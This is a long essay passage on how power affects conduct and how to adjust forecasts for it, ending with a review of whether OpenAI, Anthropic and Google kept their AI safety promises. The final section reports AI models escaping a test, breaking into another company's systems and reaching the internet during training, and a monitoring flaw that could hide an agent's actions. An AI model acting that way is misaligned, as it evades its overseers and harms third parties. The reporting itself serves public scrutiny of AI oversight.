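Effective checks also make a clean record less informative. In Ferraz and Finan's model, some corrupt mayors behave honestly in their first term to win a second. If a share π of mayors are honest, and a share λ of the corrupt ones hold back, the chance that a mayor with a clean first term is honest is

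π / (π + (1 − π)λ)

Suppose that half of all mayors are honest. If a weak check restrains 20 per cent of the corrupt ones, a clean first term raises the chance that a mayor is honest from 50 to 83 per cent. If a strong check restrains 80 per cent of them, a clean first term raises that chance only to 56 per cent. Good conduct under close supervision is therefore weak evidence of what someone will do when the supervision ends.

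### What audits achieve

The lottery sometimes picked the same town twice, which let Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016) measure the effect of the audits themselves in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* Auditors found about 8 per cent less corruption in towns they had audited before than in towns they were auditing for the first time. An audit also made police action or a conviction about 20 per cent more likely. Avis and colleagues estimate that 94 per cent of the improvement came from consequences other than losing votes, such as prosecution. That estimate depends on their model of how voters and mayors behave, but it fits the later finding that elections mattered less when prosecutions were common.

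Avis and colleagues also summarise research on similar checks elsewhere, which gives an idea of the range:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Brazilian towns learn that their chance of an audit has risen by about 20 points | About 20% less waste or corruption in local purchasing |
| Indonesian villages learn that an audit of a building project is certain | Missing money falls from 24% of spending to about 16% |
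| Buenos Aires publishes the prices that public hospitals pay | Prices of standard supplies fall by 15% |
| Puerto Rico publishes audits just before an election | Corruption falls, but the effect later fades |

These effects are much smaller than the 98 per cent fall in New York. The restaurant manager's rule, that she takes the money when G > c + qL, helps to explain why. In New York the police already knew whose car it was, so q was close to one, and the new rule raised L from nothing to losing the plates. The gain, G, was small. In Brazil, a town had on average only a 1.3 per cent chance of being selected in any one lottery, and the typical corrupt act involved about R$330,000.

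In Indonesia, two-thirds of the missing money still went missing even when officials were certain to be audited. One explanation, reported by Avis and colleagues, is that the auditors there mostly found mismanagement rather than theft. An official who is sure to be audited may still be fairly sure that the audit won't prove anything against him.

### Publishing politicians' wealth

A check can also change who stays in office. Since November 2003, candidates for state and national office in India have had to publish their assets. State elections happen at different times, so *Financial disclosure and political selection* (Fisman, Schulz and Vig, 2019) compared 11 states that voted in the 18 months before the rule with 11 that voted in the 18 months after.

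Voters can see from a politician's first disclosure how rich he is, and by comparing it with the second, how much richer he has become in office. The first disclosure had no effect on whether sitting members stood again, but when the second was due, the share who did so fell by 13 percentage points, from about 75 per cent. Runners-up, who also had to disclose but hadn't held the seat, were as likely to stand as before. A simple dislike of publishing their finances doesn't explain this pattern, because it should have made politicians in both groups drop out, starting with the first disclosure.

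In November 2016 the Indian government cancelled all 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, which forced people to put hidden cash into banks. Members in five states that voted soon afterwards were about 12 percentage points less likely to stand again than those in five states that had voted just before. Fisman and colleagues think this is because wealth had become harder to hide. Some members may also have lost the cash they needed to campaign.

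The members who did stand again became more successful. Where the sitting member and the previous runner-up both stood, the member was 5.7 percentage points less likely to win before the disclosure rule and 4.1 points more likely to win after it. So voters seem to have preferred the members who stayed. India also redrew its constituencies in 2008, around the time of the second disclosures, which might have discouraged some members from standing again. Fisman and colleagues found similar results in constituencies whose boundaries had hardly moved, but they can't completely rule out an effect from the redrawing.

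None of this shows that the remaining members stole less. There are no disclosures from before 2003 for comparison, and winners' wealth still grew faster than that of runners-up after the rule took effect.

### Having to explain a decision

Experimenters can add a check without changing anything else. *Leader power and self-serving behavior* (Rus, van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg, 2012) reports three studies in which powerful leaders acted less selfishly when they were held accountable. Accountability made less difference to leaders with little power.

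The form of the check matters too. In *Masters of the universe*, Pitesa and Thau (2013) asked people to invest other people's money. They found that power made people's choices more selfish unless they had to account for how they reached their decisions, which the study distinguishes from having to answer only for the results.

Checks on results are weakest against rare disasters. Suppose a fund manager can make a bet with a 90 per cent chance of gaining £10m for clients and a 10 per cent chance of losing £150m. The clients would lose £6m on average, but a manager who earns a bonus on gains and pays nothing towards losses will want to make the bet. Anyone judging him by results will be satisfied nine times out of ten, but someone who asks him to justify the bet beforehand can see that it is a bad one.

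Participants in these studies may have taken the demand for an explanation as a hint about how to behave, so the effects could be smaller in a real bank. But real investors also take hints about what their bosses want, and a check that works partly this way is still useful.

### Getting round the checks

Powerful people often have some control over what their overseers see. American law requires members of Congress to report share trades of more than $1,000 within 45 days, while company insiders have two working days. According to *Electoral Pressure and Strategic Disclosure of Congressional Trades*, Congress largely polices itself, and members who report late face a $200 fine that they often don't have to pay.

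The same study found that the trades members disclosed around elections were less profitable than those disclosed at other times. Members were also more likely to break the 45-day rule in election years, especially when the trade had made money. Retiring members didn't delay disclosing profitable trades, which suggests the others were hiding them from voters. If so, the prospect of an election changed when members reported their trades, but not necessarily how they traded.

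Politicians can also hide trades by reporting them in a form that is hard to read. *Unreadable Political Trades* examines congressional filings from 2014 to 2022 that computers or readers can't easily decipher. Trades in these filings were larger, earned more, and more often went through relatives' accounts. Some members may have been concealing trades, or richer members might both have better financial advisers and be slower to give up paper forms. If there was concealment, it probably involved a minority, since Chen and Sacerdote found that members' portfolios matched the market at best.

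Brazil designed its audits to make this difficult. A lottery chose the towns and the projects, so mayors had little time to prepare and auditors couldn't choose easy cases. The auditors got their jobs through a competitive exam, earned good salaries and worked in teams, all of which made them harder to bribe. A legislature that judges its own members has none of these protections.

Honest overseers can also make things worse if they know too little. Gersen and Stephenson (2014), in *Over-Accountability*, point out that even rational citizens will sometimes reward a bad decision because they can't tell it was bad. Suppose a health minister learns that a new illness is mild. Voters can see whether she closes the schools, but they can't see the evidence. If they believe competent ministers act decisively, she has a reason to close the schools even though she knows this will do harm. She might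 have left them open if no election were coming.

### Seen and unseen

These studies fit a pattern in other evidence, where powerful and wealthy people behave about as well as others, or better, when people can see them and worse when nobody can. Zhu and colleagues' pooled experiments on power and Wu and colleagues' studies of class both lean this way, and congressmen grew rich during the Civil War, when newspapers were covering other news.

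The safest conclusion is that people with power behave worse when nobody can punish them for it. The evidence covers real officials and real money in several countries, and comes from more than one method. The size of the effect varies enormously, and being seen without any risk of punishment may change their behavior very little.

There is much less evidence that powerful people behave worse than ordinary people in private. The apparent sign errors in Zhu and colleagues' paper are in the private half of the result, and Wu and colleagues found that richer people were no less helpful than poorer ones, even when unseen. The Brazilian audits and the parking records compare officials with other officials, or with themselves under different rules, so they can't show whether officials need watching more than other people do. Most New Yorkers would probably park illegally too if nobody could fine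 them. Rus and colleagues' experiments do suggest that checks matter more for people with more power, but there are only three of them.

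## How should a forecast be corrected for the effect of power?

Suppose a new mayor promises not to give town contracts to her friends' companies. A forecaster who knows how she ran a school, where she had little money to spend, thinks there is a 10 per cent chance she will break the promise. This is the baseline forecast, the probability before allowing for the effect of power. The corruption adjustment is the change the forecaster then makes to allow for how power may change her conduct. To work it out, the forecaster chooses a baseline, allows for selection, adds shifts for the other three explanations, shrinks those shifts and carries a range through to the final forecast.

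### Choosing the baseline

The forecaster could have started from the town's previous mayors instead. If 40 per cent of them gave contracts to friends, that figure already reflects the temptations of the office, the weak checks on it and any way it changed the people who held it. Adding the largest shift used below would count these effects twice and raise the forecast from 40 to 79 per cent.

| Where the baseline comes from | Explanations it already reflects | What the forecaster still has to add |
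|---|---|---|
| Earlier holders of the same office | All four | Only the ways in which this case differs |
| The person's conduct in a similar but smaller job | Selection, and part of the rest | The extra temptation, and any checks that have gone |
| The person's conduct before having power | Selection, if the temptations were real | Change, opportunity and lost checks |
| The conduct of ordinary people | None | All four |
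| The person's own promises | None | All four, and the usual gap between words and conduct |

The gap in the last row exists even without much power. In the second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues, more than half of the low-power leaders who hadn't endorsed the harmful option still chose it at least once in the last ten rounds. A forecaster who attributes the whole difference between a sincere promise and later conduct to power will greatly overestimate power's effect.

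The record of previous holders of a position is usually the better baseline if there have been many, because it doesn't require a guess about how strongly power affects people. With only three previous mayors, that record is nearly useless. If the person's own record is also available, the forecaster can adjust it for the effect of power and compare the result with the unadjusted record of previous holders. A wide gap, such as 15 per cent against 40, is a reason to look for something that one of them leaves out.

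### Allowing for selection

The mayor's record at the school already reflects selection, unless supervision there was so strict that almost anyone would have behaved well.

If the forecaster knew nothing about her, selection would matter only a little. Suppose 1 per cent of the public are extremely callous and would break such a promise 60 per cent of the time, and everyone else would break it 10 per cent of the time. The average for the public is 10.5 per cent. Even if callous people were six times as common among leaders, roughly the figure for the most ambitious one person in a million, the average for leaders would be only 13 per cent.

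The allowance should be larger for someone who takes power by force. Forethought's essay *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that anyone who decides to take over is probably less moral than average and more likely to be narcissistic or psychopathic. If 30 per cent of such people were callous, the average would rise to 25 per cent. Nobody knows the true share, but willingness to seize power is much stronger evidence about character than winning an ordinary election.

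### Adding the shifts

Each of the remaining three explanations adds a shift to the forecast's log odds. A given shift multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the starting probability, and it cannot push a probability above 100 per cent. For example, a shift of 1.71 multiplies the odds by about 5.5, which raises a probability of 0.1 per cent to 0.55 per cent, 10 per cent to 38 per cent and 90 per cent to 98 per cent.

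For the mayor, the baseline of 10 per cent is ln(0.1/0.9), or -2.20. Adding 1.71 gives -0.49, and converting back gives

1 / (1 + e^0.49) ≈ 38 per cent

The 1.71 is the shift from the least power to the most in Bendahan and colleagues' first experiment. In their second experiment, the log odds of choosing harm in every round of a stage rose by 0.94 among leaders who gained power and by 0.08 among the others. The difference, 0.86, is about half of 1.71.

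Many studies report an effect size (g) instead. Multiplying g by 1.81 converts it to log odds, because the logistic distribution, which underlies log odds, has a standard deviation of π/√3, or about 1.81. Zhu and colleagues' figure for unseen acts (g = -0.37) becomes a shift of 0.67 towards bad conduct, and their figure for visible acts (g = 0.75) becomes a shift of 1.36 towards good conduct.

| Source | Shift | 10 per cent becomes | Main weakness |
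|---|---|---|---|
| Bendahan and colleagues, first experiment | +1.71 | 38% | One choice by students, with no agreed norm to break |
| The same, halved | +0.86 | 21% | The halving is a rule of thumb |
| Bendahan and colleagues, second experiment | +0.86 | 21% | Only 168 leaders, and the largest rise came with a bigger prize |
| Giurge and colleagues, same game | +1.03 | 24% | Only 149 leaders, who had just considered moral dilemmas |
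| Zhu and colleagues, unseen acts | +0.67 | 18% | Apparent sign errors, and an interval that includes zero |
| Zhu and colleagues, visible acts | -1.36 | 3% | Ten effects from four papers |

Bendahan and colleagues call their first result an upper bound, because they hadn't told leaders what others thought a leader should do and hadn't separated the effect of power from selfishness. They did both in the second experiment. That experiment is also closer to the mayor's case, since she has publicly accepted a standard and would be breaking it. In the first experiment, the highest-earning leader made only about $9 more than the lowest-earning one, so we can learn little from it about what people do for a contract worth millions.

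The figure for unseen acts is less certain than its interval suggests, and that interval alone allows forecasts from about 10 to 31 per cent. If the effects that conflict with their own intervals have the wrong sign, the plain average of the 13 effects would lower the forecast to about 8 per cent. Helping a stranger also differs from keeping a promise, and because these experiments compared the powerful with the powerless, only part of the shift may come from having power.

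A forecaster can't simply add these figures together. The 1.71 already reflects both opportunity and change, so adding another shift because the mayor controls a large budget probably counts opportunity twice.

Lost checks do need a separate shift, since nobody could identify or punish a leader in any version of the game. Brazilian towns that learned their chance of an audit had risen by 20 percentage points had about 20 per cent less waste or corruption. Losing a check like that would add about 0.2 in log odds and raise the mayor's forecast from 10 per cent to 12. New York's parking enforcement cut violations by 98 per cent, and losing a check that strong would add about 3.9 and raise the forecast from 10 per cent to 85. Both shifts are rough, because they are based on money and tickets rather than the number of people who misbehaved. They differ so much that the forecaster has to find out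 which checks the mayor has escaped. If auditors inspected the school every year and will inspect the town just as often, the shift is zero.

Adding shifts also assumes that each has the same effect whether or not the others are present. Bendahan and colleagues used a statistical model with this assumption built in, so their separate shifts for more followers (0.89) and more options (0.81) necessarily add up to the combined one. When they let the two interact, they found weak evidence that the combined effect was larger than the sum. If temptation matters most when nobody is watching, simple addition will give too low a forecast for people who have both a large budget and no auditor.

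### Shrinking them

Published effects tend to be too large, partly because journals prefer striking results, so corrections based on them need to be reduced, which is called shrinkage. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), the best recent guide to the size of the reduction, reports attempts to repeat 274 positive findings from 164 papers. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the repeats, a drop of 58 per cent. The findings of about half the papers held up, and in about one paper in ten the repeat found a significant effect in a different direction.

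Some of that drop comes from repeating only positive findings, which are more likely to have been inflated by chance. But a forecaster who picks a striking result out of a journal is selecting in the same way. Effects shrank more in repeats that collected new data than in repeats that used existing records. So a forecaster should probably reduce a single laboratory result by more than a result from election or tax records, although the findings tested on records were also smaller to begin with.

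Cutting 1.71 by 58 per cent, the average for all of social science, leaves about 0.7, which would put the mayor at 19 per cent. But another team ran the same game and got 1.03, which is a better guide than that average. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed the same collection of repeated findings and found that estimates corrected for bias in the original study lay much closer to the repeat than to the original. This supports starting from about 1.0. López-Nicolás also warns that one original study and one repeat often contain too little information to show whether a finding is real, so 1.0 is only a starting point.

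Results that already include unpublished studies need less shrinking. In Zhu and colleagues' data, published effects were no larger than unpublished ones on average, so publication bias isn't a good reason to shrink them. It is reasonable, though, to shrink them because of the wrong signs and the small number of studies.

A second cut allows for the distance between a laboratory and a town hall. The mayor has made her promise in public, and breaking it could cost her the job. The students were anonymous and risked nothing. On the other hand, she will hold power for years, with far more to gain and with people around her who have reasons to flatter her. It isn't obvious which side is stronger. I.e., distance is a better reason for a wide range than for any exact cut. Halving the shift to 0.5 is a compromise between ignoring the experiments and treating a mayor as a student with more money.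 It gives

-2.20 + 0.5 = -1.70, or about 15 per cent

If the town had no auditor and the school did, adding 0.2 for the lost check would make it 18 per cent.

### Carrying a range through

A single figure of 15 per cent hides two large uncertainties. The forecaster's baseline might really be anywhere from 5 to 20 per cent, which is about 0.8 either side in log odds. The shift might be anywhere from -0.2 to 1.2, or 0.7 either side. Taking the worst of both gives a range of 4 to 45 per cent, but both errors are unlikely to be at their extremes together. If they are unrelated, the combined uncertainty is

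√(0.8² + 0.7²) ≈ 1.06

This gives a range of about 6 to 35 per cent around the central 15.

The range extends further above 15 per cent than below it, so its average is higher than 15 per cent. If the range covers 80 per cent of the possibilities, the average is about 18 per cent, and that is the number to give if someone wants only one. Slightly more of the uncertainty comes from the baseline than from the effect of power, so spending an afternoon talking to people who worked with her at the school may improve the forecast more than reading another paper about power.

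### Correcting a leader's own predictions

All of this is about whether the mayor will choose to break her promise. Her predictions need a different correction, because she may sincerely expect something that won't happen.

Suppose she says there is a 90 per cent chance that a new tram line will open on time, and that 30 per cent of similar lines do. The forecaster can take a weighted average of the two in log odds, with a weight of w on her estimate:

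w × 2.20 + (1 − w) × (−0.85)

The forecast is 59 per cent with a weight of 0.4 and 44 per cent with a weight of 0.2. The weights are judgements, but should depend on how good the leader's information is and how easily people can contradict her. The evidence that power makes people take less advice is stronger than the evidence that it makes them overconfident, so the most useful facts are about her advisers.

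The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *A bias towards power*, argues that deference harms powerful people in particular. Powerful people have less reason to improve their ideas if others will listen anyway, and they hear less of the criticism that would help. He points out that writers' early work is often better than what they write once famous, giving Tom Clancy as an example. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because authors usually become famous through an unusually good book, and their next ones would tend to be worse even if everybody criticised them freely.

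Estimates of risk need the same correction. If the mayor puts the chance of a serious accident during construction at 1 per cent, but 5 per cent of similar projects have had one, the forecast should be much closer to 5 per cent than to 1. The record of similar projects matters even more for rare disasters, because a leader can be wrong about the risk for years without finding out.

The forecaster should also widen the range of outcomes. Suppose the mayor is 80 per cent sure that the line will cost between £80m and £120m, but her typical error is twice as large as she thinks. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true cost will fall inside her range only about 48 per cent of the time, and an accurate 80 per cent range would be £60m to £140m. Since costs overrun more often than they fall short, the upper end should probably move further than the lower. The forecaster can use her past predictions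 to decide how much to widen the range. For example, if seven of her last ten ranges missed, they were much too narrow.

Overconfidence also affects what leaders attempt. A forecaster may have reason to raise the chance that the mayor starts the tram line and lower the chance that it works. People who assume that a sensible leader wouldn't try something so risky often set the first chance too low, and people who assume that a determined leader will succeed set the second too high.

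### Objections

The correction could be used to justify cynicism about anyone. A forecaster who dislikes the mayor can always find a reason to make a larger correction, and can dismiss every promise she keeps as public relations. People also tend to judge misdeeds more harshly when high-status people commit them, so the baseline may already include some cynicism.

Two habits limit this. The forecaster should set the shift for a type of position before considering who holds it, and apply the same shift to a politician he admires. He should also count good conduct as evidence. Suppose he thinks the mayor is equally likely to be someone who breaks 15 per cent of her promises or someone who breaks 40 per cent. If she keeps five promises that she would have gained by breaking, the chance that she is the more reliable type rises from 50 to 85 per cent. A forecaster who wouldn't change his opinion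 after that isn't using the correction.

The inputs are uncertain, but making no adjustment amounts to choosing a shift of zero, which also needs defending. The two possible mistakes are adjusting when power has no effect and failing to adjust when it does. Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting a broken promise as 1 and a kept one as 0. Lower scores are better. If power has no effect and the true chance is 10 per cent, forecasting 15 per cent worsens the average score by about 0.003. If the full shift is right and the true chance is 38 per cent, forecasting 15 instead of 10 improves it by about 0.028. If those are the only two possibilities, the modest adjustment improves the expected score when the full shift has more than about a one in ten chance of being right.

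That argument supports only a small adjustment. Forecasting 38 per cent when the true chance is 10 would worsen the score by about 0.079. The argument also doesn't support any adjustment when the person faces no more temptation and no fewer checks than before. The only remaining reason to adjust is then the possibility that power changes the person, which has the weakest evidence, so an adjustment of zero is defensible.

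The objection I find hardest to answer is that gaining power also changes what people know. A candidate may promise to keep every library open, win the election, and then learn from the accounts that the town is nearly bankrupt. Closing a library would break the promise without any corruption. The reason often doesn't matter for a forecast, since the library closes either way, but the forecaster has to include the chance of bad news in the baseline. If he leaves it out, leaders will break promises more often than he predicted, and he will wrongly raise his estimate of power's effect on them.

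Better information can also make a leader's predictions more accurate than an outsider's. The chief of a health service may have data that no journalist has seen, so her estimate should sometimes get a high weight, provided that the people who gather the data can report bad news. By contrast, a commenter in the online discussion *Seq Rerun Why Does Power Corrupt* describes rulers who have more or less random ideas and believe they are doing good because their yes-men say so. The commenter thinks this is why an official opposition is so valuable. A forecaster can quickly choose the weight by asking whether the leader has one, inside or outside the organisation.

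### Testing it on old promises

A forecaster can find out whether the adjustment helps by trying it on promises whose outcomes are already known. The steps matter, because it is easy to cheat by accident:

1. Collect promises from lists that people made at the time, such as manifestos, and not from memory, which favours the broken ones.
2. Decide in advance what counts as breaking each promise, including a promise that the leader half keeps.
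3. Have someone who doesn't know the outcomes set a baseline for each.
4. Forecast every promise with several shifts, such as 0, 0.5, 0.86 and 1.71, and compare the average Brier scores.

Suppose there are 100 promises, all with a baseline of 10 per cent, and leaders broke 16 of them.

| Shift | Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.138 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 0.135 |
| 0.86 | 21% | 0.137 |
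| 1.71 | 38% | 0.183 |

The modest shift does best, but by so little that luck could easily explain it. Reliably telling a true rate of 10 per cent from one of 15 takes about 300 promises, while telling 10 per cent from 38 takes only about 20. So a small collection of promises can rule out the largest shift but can't show whether a modest one is better than none. In practice even more promises are needed, because one leader's promises aren't independent and a single recession can break ten of them.

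The comparison also doesn't show that power is the reason an upward shift fits. Baselines might be too low because forecasters are too trusting of everyone. A better test would include promises from people with little power, such as small-town councillors, and check whether a smaller shift fits them. It should also choose the shift using half of the promises and score it on the other half.

Hidden breaches are a harder problem. If the mayor secretly gives a contract to a friend and nobody finds out, the test will count the promise as kept. The test will therefore underestimate the shift in private decisions that nobody audits, which is where people most need the estimate. Records that come to light later, such as court files or leaked accounts, can help a little. Tests of companies' pledges, including those of AI companies, have the same weakness when only the company can check whether it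 kept them.

### Applying it to oneself

Forecasters should also apply the correction to predictions about themselves. People who think they would use power well know themselves better than they know other people, but they judge themselves too favorably.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in two blog posts in October 2008. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he suggests that people may have evolved to believe sincerely that they are more moral than the current rulers, and then to exploit power once they have it, because ancestors who did so left more descendants. If so, feeling that it would be right to seize power is poor evidence that it is. He calls this running on "corrupted hardware". His remedy is a rule against cheating to seize power, even when doing so would really benefit the tribe.

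Such a rule could make sense even to someone who cares only about results. Suppose that seizing power would be best for everyone in 1 of every 100 cases where somebody considers it, and that the person would recognise such a case 95 per cent of the time. With good judgement, they would also be fooled in 2 per cent of the other cases, so when seizing power seemed right, there would be about a 32 per cent chance that it was. With judgement biased in their own favour, they might be fooled in 40 per cent of the other cases, and the chance would fall to about 2 per cent, though they would feel just as certain.

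The evolutionary story is the weakest part. It fits what people say about revolutionaries, but that doesn't test it, and there is little direct evidence that power changes people's motives. One commenter on the post told Yudkowsky to define "corrupt" and then check whether powerful people are more corrupt than others. Another argued that people can become corrupt by doing what they have always done. A builder who does favours for his friends is being a good friend, but he would be corrupt if he did the same as a politician. In that case power has changed his opportunities rather than his motives, but a would-be ruler still has reason to worry, since habits that were harmless in private life might do damage in office.

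Yudkowsky thought that power wouldn't corrupt a well-designed AI, because he sees such corruption as a human adaptation. A commenter replied that competing AIs might still find corrupt conduct advantageous. The commenter is right about opportunity and lost checks, which depend on an agent's situation. Only the change that power causes in its holder, and perhaps the selection of who gains power, could be peculiar to humans.

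Adjusting a calculation for bias, as the mayor's forecaster did, can itself be biased when the person doing it stands to gain. That person chooses the baseline, the shift and the shrinkage, and each choice is a chance to be lenient. In *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky asks, "Who says that meta-reasoning is immune from corruption?" He says that people who come to him thinking they have outgrown an ethical rule always want to loosen it. He adds that some kinds of act occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the person never considered, so even an unbiased calculation can leave out the largest harm. Another commenter on the earlier post also said that unpredictable results matter as well as human bias.

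Yudkowsky doesn't claim that such rules should bind in every situation. He finds the case of the Norwegian saboteurs who sank a ferry in the Second World War to keep heavy water from the German atomic programme difficult. They didn't warn the watchman who had let them stay aboard, and 18 people died. He can't bring himself to condemn them, though he thinks Germany probably wouldn't have got the bomb anyway.

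Rules like this can also stop people thinking. *Naive consequentialism as a thought terminating cliche*, a post from 2025, accepts that someone planning to overthrow a president and take his place should doubt their own motives. But it argues that someone considering writing misleading articles for a good cause would gain no power and would risk their self-image, so their bias probably runs against doing it. The correction therefore depends on which way the bias runs, though the articles could still be a bad idea because they could destroy readers' trust. Yudkowsky's own post concedes this in a thought experiment about creatures that exaggerate the harm of helping themselves. Without the opposite rule, they would be afraid to breathe in case they used up someone else's oxygen.

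Someone who knows the danger might reason that if power corrupts everybody, they will do no worse than whoever gets the job instead. That can be a fair argument for standing in an election, where somebody has to win and voters can remove them later, but it is a bad argument for creating a new position with no checks, because otherwise there may be nobody with that much power.

To avoid favouring themselves in the forecast, someone offered a powerful job could write down, before accepting, what they would count as abusing it, and ask a colleague who gains nothing from the appointment to estimate the chance that they will do so. They could then apply the same shift they would use for a rival. If the colleague says 5 per cent, the modest shift raises it to 8 per cent and the full shift to 23. A person who finds either figure insulting can ask for an audit, a fixed term or a deputy with a veto,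 any of which would lower the risk even if people disagree about their character.

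## Have AI companies and their leaders done what they said they would?

A forecaster who wants to know whether an AI company will keep a promise should start with how often similar companies have kept theirs. As in any test on old promises, the list should come before the outcomes. That is only partly possible, because anyone who follows AI already knows how the famous promises ended. The next best thing is a rule that ignores outcomes. Here the promise must be public, must limit the company or let outsiders check it, and must be clear enough for an outsider to judge. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three of the leading developers, the rule picks out these eight, though a longer search would find more:

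- Google, June 2018: build no AI for weapons.
- OpenAI, March 2019: keep its new profit-making arm under the control of a non-profit board.
- Anthropic, September 2023: pause training if safety measures fall behind.
- OpenAI, December 2023: release no model that it still rates above "medium" risk after safeguards.
- Anthropic, February 2026: publish risk reports and have outsiders review them.
- OpenAI, August 2026: strengthen its monitoring of models during training.
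- Anthropic, September 2026: bring in evaluators who can publish their key findings freely.
- OpenAI, September 2026: give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

Many companies also made joint promises to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and outside researchers have graded how well the companies kept them.

A company can fail to keep a promise because rivals make it harder to keep, because the company learns something new, because the wording was never binding, or because the company or its leader has become too powerful for anyone to enforce it.

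### OpenAI's non-profit board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. When it set up a profit-making arm in 2019 to raise money, it said the non-profit's board would stay in charge. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told an interviewer in June 2023 that the board could fire him and that this was important.

The board did fire Altman that November, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The directors may have been wrong, and they never explained their decision well. A law firm's review later concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. But Altman would probably have returned even if the directors had been right, because the staff and Microsoft backed him before anyone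 had examined the board's reasons. This is the clearest case on the list of power overriding a promise, though it shows that a check failed, not that power had changed Altman.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the non-profit would own shares but no longer be in control. It was competing for capital, and investors wanted ordinary shares in return for the huge sums it needed. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control. Under the final terms, the non-profit owns about a quarter of the company and appoints its directors. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that had opposed the restructuring, says the non-profit kept total control only in the narrow area of safety and security. OpenAI has therefore kept this promise in part, and much of what survived is due to the two attorneys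 general.

### Google and weapons

After thousands of its employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or some kinds of surveillance. It deleted that promise in February 2025. Two senior executives wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law.

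Google's promise was clear, so vagueness doesn't explain why the company withdrew it. Competition could, since rival AI companies had recently started working with defence contractors. But Google's employees had also lost influence. In 2018 Google let the drone contract lapse after they protested, whereas in 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after protests over a contract with the Israeli government. If Google made the promise because of staff pressure, the weakening of that pressure could explain the withdrawal just as well as competition does.

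### Safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for testing its models for dangerous abilities and responding to any it finds. Anthropic's first framework, as PC Gamer quotes it, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures can't keep up. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a careful company that paused alone would fall behind. Anthropic turned a demanding security standard that its old policy would have required into a recommendation for the whole industry. It did not lower any existing safeguards, and it added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. Semafor reported that one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments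 "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word. Their strongest argument is that competition wasn't new. Anthropic already had powerful rivals in September 2023, and its first policy foresaw a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. Anthropic may have hoped that rivals or governments would follow its example and found that they didn't, which would be new information of a sort. In its favour, it announced the change openly, and there is no good evidence that it trained a model the old rule forbade. Still, if a company can rewrite a limit before the limit constrains it, it has promised little more than to announce the change.

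OpenAI's limits didn't last as long. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) cited them in an account of how it was meeting its voluntary commitments, and two months later it revised the limits. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar.

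The first of these changes is smaller than it sounds. OpenAI assigned the old ratings after taking safeguards into account, so it could already release a dangerous model if its safeguards brought the rating down to medium. The clause about rivals does loosen the rule, and it makes competition part of it. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and announce any adjustment it made under this clause.

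OpenAI also stopped testing specifically for persuasion, where recent models had reached medium risk, and added categories for models that could copy themselves or hide their abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. The change could mean that OpenAI had learned which risks those were, or that it dropped a test that was about to become inconvenient.

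In August 2026 OpenAI began to rewrite the framework again, this time after some of its unreleased models had escaped from a test in July and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There were also early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI has since released Astra. The 2023 rule would have stopped OpenAI from even developing a model that still rated "Critical" after safeguards. Whether Astra would have passed depends on how good its safeguards are, and OpenAI itself would have judged that.

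### Two promises kept

Anthropic has produced the risk reports it promised in February. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of the first report about AI automating AI research. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, which anticipated revisions that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. This suggests the review had some influence. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) had a separate section of rules for choosing reviewers and giving them access.

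OpenAI has extended its monitoring. From 21 July to 11 August, it let one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits, examine the system that monitors its AI agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected safeguards in use, but the evaluators haven't checked the fixes.

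The system now covers every evaluation and every frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through it, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This was an easy test, since OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved the system. A real incident in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later.

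New facts seem to be the best explanation for the improvement, but METR's findings don't explain all of it, since OpenAI was already expanding the system during the review. Keeping this promise was also in OpenAI's own interest, because a company gains nothing from models that break into other people's computers.

### Letting evaluators in

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later. Yet on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not describe all of its discussions.

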